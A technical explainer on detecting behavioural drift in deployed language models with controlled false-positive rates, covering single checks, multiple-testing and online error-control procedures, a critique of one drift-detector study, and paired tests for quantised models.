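# Detecting Behavioural Drift in Deployed AI Models with Controlled False-Positive Rates

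## What a drift check compares, and what its false-positive rate means

Most people use a large language model through an app or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the provider can change it without renaming it or telling anyone. Behavioural drift is a change over time in the distribution of a model's outputs, or of scores computed from them, on comparable inputs. To look for it, users, auditors and providers compare new outputs with a baseline, a stored record of the model's earlier behaviour. A check is one statistical comparison of one measured behaviour with its baseline at one time.

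Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two batches of answers from an unchanged model will differ somewhat. This makes it hard to tell a real change from random variation, and to keep checking week after week without regularly raising false alarms.

### Real changes and apparent ones

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists the usual ways a deployed model changes. Its provider may fine-tune it (train it further on selected data), apply more reinforcement learning, quantise it (store its weights, the learned numbers, at lower precision to reduce running costs) or replace it with a smaller model trained to imitate it. The provider may also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's input, without changing the weights.

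Changes can also occur in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced weeks of complaints about its programming tool to three product changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, and a system-prompt instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic later tested the prompt by removing lines one at a time and linked the instruction to a 3% drop on one evaluation. None of the three changes affected the API, so an outside auditor who sent test prompts there would have found nothing wrong.

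Serving software can also fail for only a fraction of requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that at first sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to wrongly configured servers. A later load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. When 0.8% of requests are affected, a random sample of 100 outputs has about a 45% chance of containing no affected requests.

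A score can also change when the model has not. If users start asking more dangerous questions, the refusal rate rises even though the model treats each question as it did before. The scoring rule matters as much. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly and passed their tests fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks. With the extra text removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. The formatting change would break software that expected bare code, but the model's programming skill had improved. If a second language model does the scoring, a change in that model can also change the score.

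Test conditions can change a reading even when the model stays the same. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found that readings of one unmodified open model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reported a far larger shift. In simulated conversations with users prone to delusion, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times more negative than positive behaviour in August 2025, but by October the balance had reversed through the same API. Another group ran the August test, so differences in set-up might explain some of the change, although the older GPT-4o scored about the same both times.

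### Which outputs, and which baseline

A monitor that reruns fixed prompts rules out changes in the inputs as a source of apparent drift. But it can detect drift only in the behaviour its prompts test, and Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the faults that users were reporting in 2026. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and route them to a better model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) calls for prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

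Scoring live traffic captures the behaviour users encounter. InfoQ (2026) describes one example, Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, in which she found the model moving from reading first towards editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims. Tasks and users also differ from month to month, so anyone comparing scores across months has to show that these differences do not explain the change.

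The baseline can be fixed at one date or roll forward with the stream. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) uses a rolling baseline, comparing adjacent windows of 24 hourly samples. Rolling baselines work well for abrupt changes but poorly for gradual ones. If a refusal rate climbs by half a percentage point a day, each day looks like the day before, but comparison with a baseline fixed at the start shows a gap of 10 points after twenty days. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for deployed agents that learn or face shifting inputs, where some departure from the starting point is expected.

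### One check, worked through

Take a baseline of 100 outputs, of which 10 are refusals, and a new batch of 100 outputs on comparable prompts, of which 20 are refusals. The null hypothesis is that the underlying refusal rate is the same in both periods. Under it, the best estimate of that common rate pools the two batches: 30 refusals in 200 outputs, or 0.15. The test statistic divides the observed difference by its standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by chance alone:

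z = (0.20 − 0.10) / √(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.10 / 0.0505 ≈ 1.98

If the null hypothesis holds, z approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a value at least 1.98 from zero in either direction occurs about 4.8% of the time. This is the p-value, 0.048. It is not the probability that the model is unchanged, which also depends on how often such models change.

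The monitor needs a rule fixed in advance, such as raising an alarm whenever the p-value is at or below 0.05. The per-check false-positive rate is the probability that a single check raises an alarm when nothing has changed, and this rule sets it at about 5%. In this example, the p-value is just low enough to raise an alarm. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the normal approximation, gives a p-value of about 0.07 on the same counts, so it would not raise one. When the evidence is this close to the threshold, the result depends on which test is used, which is a good reason to choose the test before seeing the data.

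The effect size is the magnitude of the change, in this case 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 19.8. Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a stated size. If the true rate had doubled from 10% to 20%, a check with 100 outputs on each side would raise an alarm only about 51% of the time, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the rate has not changed. Raising the power to 80% takes about 200 outputs on each side.

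Kaplan instead starts with a given design and works out the smallest drift it can reliably detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the minimum detectable drift is 2.8 standard errors, or about 14 points with the 5-point standard error from the refusal example. Halving this minimum takes four times as many independent questions.

All these figures assume that the outputs are independent, which is often untrue in deployed systems. In the 2025 incident, Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to a faulty server would probably be sent there again. Suppose the 100 outputs on each side came from 20 conversations of five outputs each, with a correlation of 0.5 within a conversation. The variance of the difference would triple, z would fall to 1.14, and the p-value would rise to about 0.25. An analyst who ignored the grouping would have a false-positive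 rate far above the nominal 5%.

One can test the advertised false-positive rate by comparing a model with itself. Kaplan drew two samples from each of 40 model configurations and counted how often the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. This happened in 2 of 40 comparisons for self-interested behaviour, 1 of 40 for acceptance of oversight and none of 40 for harmful requests. At a true rate of 5%, we would expect about 2 for each behaviour. Forty comparisons are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since a true rate of 10% would still give 2 or fewer about a fifth of the time, but they are enough to reveal a rate far above 5%.

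### From one check to many

Drift monitoring involves multiple checks, whether of several behaviours or of one behaviour over time. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in a stated set of checks. For 20 independent checks at 5% each, on an unchanged model, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Correlation between the checks changes this figure, but the family-wise rate cannot exceed the sum of the individual rates. Correction procedures reduce it by requiring stronger evidence before any check raises an alarm.

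The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false. In 1,000 checks of the size used in the example above, 50 might be on behaviours that really have doubled. About 25 of those would raise an alarm, and so would 47 or 48 of the 950 checks on unchanged behaviours. Roughly two-thirds of the alarms would then be false, even though each check has a 5% false-positive rate. A team that can investigate some false alarms may accept a stated false discovery rate, but a regulator for whom even one wrongful accusation is serious will care more about the family-wise rate.

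Both measures need a stated set of checks, but a monitor that runs indefinitely has no last check. Engineers who watch continuous streams use the average run length, the expected number of observations before a monitor raises a false alarm on an unchanged stream. If checks are independent, and each uses 100 new outputs and has a 5% false-positive rate, the average run length is 20 checks, or 2,000 outputs. Checks that reuse one baseline sample are not independent, because a baseline that is low by chance makes every later check more likely to raise a false alarm. The detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. For the doubled refusal rate, it averages about 200 outputs. Lowering the per-check false-positive rate to 0.1% raises the average run length to 1,000 checks and the average delay to about 1,100 outputs.

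A long average run length is a different promise from a bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Xie describes a monitor by its alarm time τ, the first moment at which a detection statistic crosses a threshold. In that notation, with both statements referring to an unchanged stream:

- average run length: the expected value of τ is at least some large number, such as 1,000 checks;
- ever-alarm bound: the probability that τ is finite is at most some small number, such as 5%.

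The monitor with the 0.1% per-check rate satisfies the run-length condition, yet it has a 63% chance of a false alarm within its first 1,000 checks, and a false alarm is certain if it runs forever. The average run length also gives little information about the risk of early false alarms. For example, a monitor that raised a false alarm at its first check half the time, and at its 2,000th check otherwise, would have an average run length of about 1,000. Under a 5% ever-alarm bound, at least 95% of unchanged streams never produce an alarm, and the average run length is infinite.

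The stronger guarantee usually slows detection, particularly when the change comes late in a long quiet stream. It suits an auditor whose alarm amounts to a public accusation against a provider. An operations team that spends an hour on each alarm and then restarts the monitor may do better with a long run length and a short delay. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values, from which e-processes are built. An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if nothing has changed. The probability that it ever reaches 20 on an unchanged stream is at most 1 in 20. A monitor that alarms at 20 is anytime-valid, meaning its false-positive guarantee holds however often people inspect the data and whenever they stop.

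### From the GPT-4 comparison to dedicated tests

Much of the public concern about drift comes from a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, who gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the models were asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 almost always answered that the number was composite. It scored about 50% because half the numbers were prime, and it would have scored close to 100% on a test made up only of composites.

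On 100 sensitive questions, GPT-4's rate of direct answers dropped from 21% to 5%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 2% to 8%. The check worked above gives a p-value of about 0.0008 for GPT-4 and 0.052 for GPT-3.5, so the evidence for the second shift is much weaker. Both versions of each model were asked the same questions, so a paired test, which compares the answers question by question, would suit these data better. For an opinion survey, the researchers did measure noise by running a single version twice, and 2.8% and 7.0% of answers changed. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed. Kaplan complains that neither this study nor several like it state how small a change their measurements could detect.

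Dedicated tests have since provided explicit error guarantees. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) compares outputs from a baseline model with those of the model under scrutiny, controls false positives, and lets the auditor set a tolerance below which a shift does not count. The tolerance changes the null hypothesis. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* defines "unchanged" as having identical weights, so even a harmless retraining is a true positive. With a tolerance, the same retraining may not count as a change. Two monitors that both control false positives at 5% can therefore correctly give different results for the same model.

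Official guidance has not settled these choices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers on monitoring after deployment. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of 9 March 2026, lists "detecting performance degradation and drift" among the barriers it highlights. The report itself, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also lists setting performance baselines as a gap and records calls for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Another said that the field ignores measuring uncertainty in monitoring. The report recommends no statistical test or acceptable false-positive rate, and it does not settle how often to monitor. Moving from weekly to hourly checks at the same per-check false-positive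 rate multiplies the expected number of false alarms by 168.

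## Standard drift tests repeated for thirty days on unchanged data

A daily monitor's false-alarm rate depends on the test as well as the schedule. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common drift detectors once a day for 30 simulated days on unchanged data. The data came from Adult Income, a public census dataset with about 30,000 usable rows and 14 features, such as age and occupation. These features are inputs to a conventional prediction model, not outputs of a language model, but monitoring 14 measured behaviours instead would pose the same statistical problem.

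Each day Singh drew a random batch of rows and compared it with a fixed baseline. Batches ranged from 50 to 500 rows in steps of 50, and every configuration ran with five random seeds.

### Five detectors

- The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to monitor credit-scoring models, sorts a feature's values into bins and adds up (P − Q) × ln(P/Q), where Q is a bin's share of the baseline and P its share of the new batch. Singh used ten bins and the usual industry alarm threshold of 0.2.
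- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest gap between a feature's two cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole rows, measuring whether they resemble each other more within each sample than between samples. Its p-value comes from shuffling rows between the samples 100 times.
- Least-squares density difference (LSDD) estimates the gap between the two samples' probability densities and uses the same shuffling.
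- Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new rows from baseline rows. It raises an alarm if the classifier's AUC, a measure of how well it separates the two, reaches 0.6 (guessing gives 0.5).

In a second experiment, with batches of 200, Singh gradually shifted the age feature by 5 to 20 years over ten days and measured the share of drift days with an alarm. The table gives the average number of false-alarm days out of 30, and then these detection rates.

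| Detector | 50 rows | 100 rows | 200 rows | 500 rows | 5-year shift | 10-year shift | 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 40% | 66% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 48% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% | 46% |

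PSI's false alarms at small batch sizes follow largely from its fixed threshold. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses the standard approximation that PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the two sample sizes, follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of bins minus one. With 50 new rows and ten bins, an unchanged feature therefore has an average PSI of about 0.18 and exceeds 0.2 about 35% of the time. With 14 such features, at least one false alarm is almost certain every day. At 100 rows, the approximation predicts about 7 false-alarm days, far below the 29 Singh observed. The excess may come from rare values, which leave some bins nearly empty and make the logarithm in PSI very large.

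At 500 rows, a 5% test of one feature would put the threshold near 0.034. The customary 0.2 is about six times higher, which explains the lack of false alarms but also means the test misses moderate changes. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) describe how to simulate a threshold for each sample size instead. They find rules of thumb hard to justify statistically, but they also distrust p-values from very large samples, which can flag changes too small to matter.

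MMD's failure to detect even a 20-year shift may come from the scale of the features. Adult Income includes a census weight with values in the hundreds of thousands, and Singh lists no rescaling. Without rescaling, that one column could dominate the distance between rows.

### Fourteen checks a day

A detector that tests each feature separately runs 14 checks a day. If the features are independent and each check has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm on an unchanged day is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%, which works out to about 15 false-alarm days a month.

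The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error α by the number of checks, m. Suppose m₀ of the checks are on unchanged features, and each check raises an alarm only if its p-value is at most α/m. The probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities, so:

P(at least one false alarm) ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α

This argument holds however the checks depend on one another, but it requires each p-value to be valid on its own, so a check that treats outputs from the same conversation as independent breaks the guarantee.

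For 14 features, the corrected threshold is 0.05/14, or about 0.0036, which lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 5% a day. Over 30 independent days, the chance of at least one false alarm is still about 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). Keeping that chance to about 5% for the whole month requires correcting for all 420 checks, which lowers the threshold to 0.05/420, or about 0.00012.

The stricter thresholds reduce power. In the earlier example of a doubled refusal rate, with 100 outputs on each side, correcting for 14 checks cuts power from 51% to about 17%, and correcting for 420 cuts it to 3%. Raising power to 80% at the strictest threshold takes about 560 outputs on each side, compared with 200 for one uncorrected check. The required sample grows far more slowly than the number of checks, so even a large correction may be practical for a team that can collect more outputs.

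### A correction with no measured effect

Singh writes that Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms for KS, MMD and LSDD but made them less sensitive. The abstract on the ICLR 2026 workshop page for *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* repeats the claim. But the paper's appendix lists the same false-alarm counts with and without the correction, for all three detectors and all ten batch sizes. The detection results include no Bonferroni rows, so no published figures support the claimed loss of sensitivity either. Singh also gives the corrected threshold for 14 features as about 0.007, which is the correct value for seven features.

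The uncorrected counts are suspiciously low. The tests covered 1,500 unchanged days across all batch sizes and seeds. At a 5% threshold, uncorrected KS tests on 14 independent features would raise alarms on about 770 of those days, and even a single daily test would raise about 75. The reported averages imply 11 alarm days for KS, 17 for LSDD and 9 for MMD. With so few alarms, the "persistent fluctuations" across batch sizes that Singh describes mean very little, because the difference between an average of 0.2 and one of 0.4 is a single alarm day across five seeds.

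For MMD and LSDD, a correction for 14 features makes little sense, because each runs only one test a day on all the features together. Their low counts are consistent with a monitor that used the strict threshold throughout. With 100 shuffles, a p-value below 0.007 requires the test statistic to be higher for the real data than for every shuffle, which happens on at most about 1% of unchanged days, or 15 in 1,500.

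The KS results may have a different explanation. Singh's software list includes alibi-detect, an open-source library from the company Seldon, whose KS detector applies a Bonferroni correction across features by default, according to Seldon's documentation for *alibi_detect.cd.ks*. If Singh kept that setting, the "standard" KS results were already corrected. The many tied values in categorical features would lower the count further. Neither explanation is confirmed, and the default setting alone would make the two sets of counts identical only if both also used the same threshold.

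The finding about PSI at small batch sizes is still credible because the chi-square approximation independently predicts the near-daily alarms at 50 rows. The detection rates are usable, but only for one dataset and one shifted feature, and the thresholds behind some of them are uncertain. Singh's experiment can't be used to estimate how much the Bonferroni correction helps or hurts.

### Overlapping samples

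Many monitors add each new observation to the data they have already tested, so successive tests share most of their data. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration of how this affects false alarms in drift monitoring. They simulated streams of 100 observations from a normal distribution with mean zero. From the 20th observation onwards, they tested after each one whether the mean of all the data so far differed from zero, making 81 tests per stream.

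At a threshold of 0.05, about 23% of 10,000 simulated streams produced at least one false alarm, compared with the 98.4% expected if the 81 tests were independent. The average number of false alarms per stream was 4.1, almost exactly the 81 × 0.05 that independent tests would give. Overlap between the tests therefore concentrated the false alarms in fewer streams, with an average of about 18 in each stream that had any, without changing the expected number overall. A run of alarms could easily mislead an engineer who treats it as confirmation of a change, because the later tests mostly reuse the data that caused the first alarm.

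The simulation also shows how conservative Bonferroni can be when checks are strongly related. A threshold of 0.005 kept the chance of any false alarm to 3.6%, whereas Bonferroni would require one of 0.0006 for 81 tests. But the 3.6% rate depends on stopping at 100 observations. If testing continued forever at a fixed threshold, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

Ackerman and colleagues instead adopted change point models, which compare the data before and after each possible change point. The alarm thresholds rise at first so that each observation has the same chance of causing a false alarm, given that none has occurred yet. If that chance is 1 in 5,000, the average run length before a false alarm is 5,000 observations.

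### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

When all the day's p-values are available together, Holm's procedure can detect more changes than Bonferroni with the same bound on false alarms. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. The procedure can raise a false alarm only if it rejects the smallest p-value among the m₀ unchanged checks. At most m − m₀ rejections can come before that one, so its threshold is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of m₀ valid p-values falls that low is at most α, again under any dependence.

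The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kα/m, then raises alarms for the k smallest. The guarantee holds if the checks are independent or have a particular form of positive dependence. Dividing α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m extends the guarantee to any form of dependence, but makes the threshold about 3.3 times stricter for 14 checks.

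Suppose the five smallest of a day's 14 p-values are 0.001, 0.0037, 0.009, 0.013 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.2. Testing at 0.05 without correction raises five alarms. Bonferroni raises one, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. The false discovery rate is an average over a set of alarms, so it does not give the probability that a particular alarm is false, which is called the local false discovery rate.

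When a model has not changed, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate that Benjamini–Hochberg controls equals the probability of raising any alarm. A team that runs the procedure afresh each day at 5% therefore has a 79% chance of a false alarm within 30 independent days, the same as a team that applies Bonferroni separately each day.

### Monitoring with no last day

A Bonferroni correction for 420 checks covers only the first 30 days. If a team keeps using the 0.00012 threshold after that and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches about 46% after a year and 95% after five. The average run length, or mean time to the first false alarm, is about 600 days, but with any fixed threshold above zero, the chance of a false alarm approaches 100% as monitoring continues.

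Alpha spending limits the total chance of a false alarm to α, however many checks the monitor runs. The tth check gets a threshold of αγₜ, where the weights γₜ add up to 1 over an infinite sequence. The limit follows from the Bonferroni argument, and *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) confirms that it holds for any dependence between p-values. A simple choice is γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)). With α = 0.05, this makes the threshold 0.025 on the first check, 0.000054 on the 30th and 0.0000004 on the 365th.

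Late changes become very hard to detect. With one daily check of the refusal rate and 100 outputs on each side of the comparison, the power to detect a doubling starts at about 40% and falls to 2% by day 30. Splitting the same false-positive budget equally over a known 30-day period gives 12% power every day, but leaves nothing for day 31. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) describes the same trade-off for medical trials that keep adding treatments. *The Online Closure Principle* (2022) derives a version of alpha spending that never does worse than the original and sometimes does better, but its budget is still limited.

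Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that this conflict is unavoidable. A monitor with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm even when nothing changes. If someone waits for that alarm and then reports it, the false discovery rate and the family-wise error rate are both 100%, however long the wait.

Their alternative, error over patience, divides the error rate by the expected monitoring time. A team that accepts a 10% false discovery rate over an expected year of monitoring would set the limit at 0.10/365 per day. This also ensures an average run length of at least 3,650 days. The guarantee is weaker than alpha spending's because the permitted error grows with the expected duration, but the monitor does not have to become steadily less sensitive.

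### Earning back the error budget

Online false-discovery-rate procedures evaluate each check as it arrives and don't need the total number of checks in advance. They start with a small error budget and add to it whenever they raise an alarm. This is justified because the false discovery rate is a proportion, so more alarms leave room for more false ones.

Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, set out the rule for LORD++, the improved form of a procedure called LORD. With a starting budget w₀, total limit α and past alarms at times τ₁, τ₂ and so on, the next threshold is:

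αₜ = w₀γₜ + (α − w₀)γₜ₋τ₁ + α × (γₜ₋τ₂ + γₜ₋τ₃ + …)

The rule keeps the sum of all thresholds so far, divided by the number of alarms (or by 1 if there are none), at or below α. With α = 0.05, w₀ = 0.025 and the weights from the alpha-spending example, the 30th threshold is 0.000027 after 29 checks without an alarm. If the 29th check had raised the first alarm, the 30th threshold would be about 0.0125.

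SAFFRON (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) uses its budget more selectively than LORD, which counts every check against it. With its usual setting, SAFFRON counts only checks with p-values above 0.5, but counts each of them twice. On unchanged behaviours, half the p-values exceed 0.5, so the total is about right. Changed behaviours seldom produce such large p-values, so they use little of the budget and leave more for other checks.

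Both procedures work best when there are many checks and many real changes. Robertson and colleagues applied several methods to 172,328 p-values from a mouse-genetics database. Alpha spending produced 795 discoveries, LORD++ 8,517 and SAFFRON 14,268, compared with 12,907 for Benjamini–Hochberg, which used all the p-values at once. On seven p-values from a prostate-cancer trial, LORD++ produced no discoveries, while a Bonferroni correction that allowed for 20 treatments produced one. Robertson and colleagues consider online methods most powerful with more than 1,000 tests, but a month of Singh's daily checks includes only 420.

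While an unchanged model triggers no alarms, LORD regains no error budget and behaves exactly like alpha spending with the smaller budget w₀. After a real change, such as a doubling of refusals, a monitor that keeps using the old baseline may raise a correct alarm every day, and each alarm loosens the thresholds for the other behaviours. With ninety-five such alarms, five false alarms about other behaviours would still leave the overall false discovery proportion at 5%. Counting each persistent change once and then resetting its baseline avoids much of this problem.

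The procedures differ in what they guarantee and when a monitor can use them:

| Procedure | What it controls | Dependence between checks | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Family-wise error rate | Any | The number of checks |
| Holm | Family-wise error rate | Any | All p-values together |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | False discovery rate | Independent or positively dependent; any with a stricter threshold | All p-values together |
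| Alpha spending | Family-wise error rate, indefinitely | Any | A spending schedule |
| LORD++ and SAFFRON | False discovery rate at each fixed time | Independent, or positively dependent over short stretches | A spending schedule and the record of past results |

*Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (Fisher, 2021) extends the guarantee to short-range positive dependence. Neither LORD nor SAFFRON has the same guarantee if the team chooses when to stop after looking at the results. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) covers this case with a variant called SupLORD. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023) offers e-LOND, which is valid under any dependence at fixed times but needs e-values instead of p-values.

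Daily checks that share one baseline sample do not meet Fisher's conditions, because their results stay correlated however many days apart they are. If each daily batch has n outputs and the baseline has m, the correlation between any two days' test statistics is n/(n + m), which is 0.5 when both have 100. In the simulations that Robertson and colleagues review, LORD++ and SAFFRON stayed within their limits in trials with a shared control group, but SAFFRON exceeded its limit in some two-sided tests with correlations of 0.5 in either direction. For daily batches of 100, a baseline of 1,900 outputs reduces the correlation to 0.05, and the team has to collect that baseline only once.

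## The same benchmark questions before and after a change

The refusal-rate example treated old and new outputs as two separate samples. A monitor that chooses its own prompts can instead ask the same questions each time and compare the results question by question. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) develops a test for this kind of data. The test is intended for providers that make a model cheaper or faster to run and need to know whether its accuracy has dropped. It works equally well on a hosted model before and after a suspected change.

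Some results will differ even if nothing important has changed. Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next word, identical weights can give different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. That order can depend on the hardware, the software and even which other requests share the batch. Occasionally the difference changes which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. Kübler and colleagues use the term "flip" for a question whose score changes.

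### Counting the flips

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after a change:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 650 | 60 |
| **Wrong before** | 40 | 250 |

Accuracy has fallen from 71% to 69%. The 900 questions with unchanged scores contribute nothing to that difference, and McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, ignores them. If both versions are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so the number of losses among the 100 flips behaves like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. With b losses and c gains:

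z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (60 − 40) / √100 = 2.0

The normal approximation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.046, while the exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.057. Kübler and colleagues use the exact version and look only for losses, which gives 0.028 here. A one-sided test is reasonable for a team that would never act on an improvement, if it decides this in advance. Detecting drift in either direction requires the two-sided test.

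An unpaired test on the same results finds much weaker evidence:

z = 0.02 / √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1000) ≈ 0.98, with a p-value of about 0.33

The unpaired formula allows for one version getting harder questions by chance, which can't happen when both answer the same ones. Its standard error is 2.05 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the paired test. In general, if both versions have accuracy γ and a share f of N questions flips, the variance of the difference is 2γ(1 − γ)/N for the unpaired test and f/N for the paired one. Kübler and colleagues give 50% accuracy and 10% flips as typical values for quantised models, which makes the unpaired variance five times too large.

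To detect a drop of δ with 80% power at a two-sided 5% significance level, the paired test needs about 7.85 × f/δ² questions, where f is the fraction of questions that flip. If 10% flip, detecting a 2-point drop takes about 2,000 questions. The unpaired test needs about 8,200 in each period.

McNemar's test responds only to a net change in accuracy. When Kübler and colleagues tested a ready-made 8-bit version of one model, it got 1,095 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 1,106 right that the original had got wrong. The test therefore did not flag the change, even though 8.7% of the scores had flipped, compared with 1.3% when the original model was rerun. An auditor interested in any change of behaviour might want an alarm in this case, but Kübler and colleagues object that there is no principled null hypothesis for the flip rate, since a harmless change of hardware also causes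 flips. Repeated runs of the unchanged model can supply a reference rate, but an alarm based on it may mean only that the provider has switched to different chips.

### Quantised models as a trial

The main experiments used three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1) and one base model. The six benchmarks contained 25,282 questions in total, or 20,282 for the 70B model, which skipped the mathematics benchmark because of a problem reading its answers.

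Kübler and colleagues first made four changes to the 8B set-up that should not affect accuracy: they reran the same command, switched the serving software, used one processor instead of eight, and moved to an older type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of scores flipped, but none of the tests raised an alarm. In the rerun, 328 of the 331 flips were on the mathematics benchmark, probably because long written solutions give a small numerical difference more chances to change the answer.

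Four comparisons without an alarm say little about the false-positive rate, since a test with a 20% rate would pass all four 41% of the time. Better evidence comes from the exact coin-toss calculation and from simulations. The simulations also cover a further problem, which is how to combine several benchmarks. Kübler and colleagues propose three methods:

- The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all benchmarks and runs McNemar's test once.
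- The max-drop test calculates z for each benchmark, takes the largest, and compares it with the largest value in simulations where every flip is a fair coin toss.
- Fisher's method adds up −2 ln(p) over T benchmarks and compares the total with a chi-square distribution with 2T degrees of freedom.

They simulated between 1 and 20 benchmarks with 500 to 10,000 questions each and 10% flips, repeating each configuration 1,000 times. Each method kept its false-positive rate at or below 5%, within simulation error. The pooled test had the most power when every benchmark fell by 0.4 points, and the max-drop test had the most when a single benchmark fell by 1.6 points. Fisher's method ranked between them in both cases.

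In the experiments on real models, Kübler and colleagues flag a degradation if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. The Bonferroni argument limits the false-positive rate of this rule to 15%, not 5%. They report that the actual rate in simulations was usually below that limit. A selection of their results:

| Model and change | Drop in points | Flips | Pooled p | Max-drop p | Fisher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
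| 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| 8B, 8-bit attention cache | 0.79 | 9.0% | < 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 8B, 8-bit weights only | 0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 0.61 | 4.2% | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 70B, 8-bit attention cache | 0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

(The attention cache stores intermediate results for the text processed so far, and activations are the values that pass between a model's layers.)

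The paper's abstract claims that the tests make it possible to confidently attribute drops of 0.3% to real degradation. That claim rests on the last row, where the evidence is weak. Keeping the false-positive rate of the three-test rule at 5% requires a p-value of at most 0.017, and none of the three is that small. The 0.61-point drop is much more convincing, because it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 51 p-values from the 17 comparisons in the main results.

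A test of this size could still detect a drop close to 0.3 points. With 20,282 questions and a flip rate of 4.2%, the one-sided pooled test has 80% power to detect a drop of about 0.36 points and 65% power to detect a drop of 0.29 points.

The 8-bit-weights version shows how a single benchmark can trigger the rule. It barely changed overall, but on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lost 17 correct answers and gained 4. Two of the three p-values fall below the stricter 0.017 threshold. Kübler and colleagues nevertheless describe only the other two 8B versions in the table as clearly flagged. Chance seems a plausible explanation for the GPQA loss, because the 4-bit version of the same model, which rounds its weights far more coarsely, lost only about half as much on GPQA.

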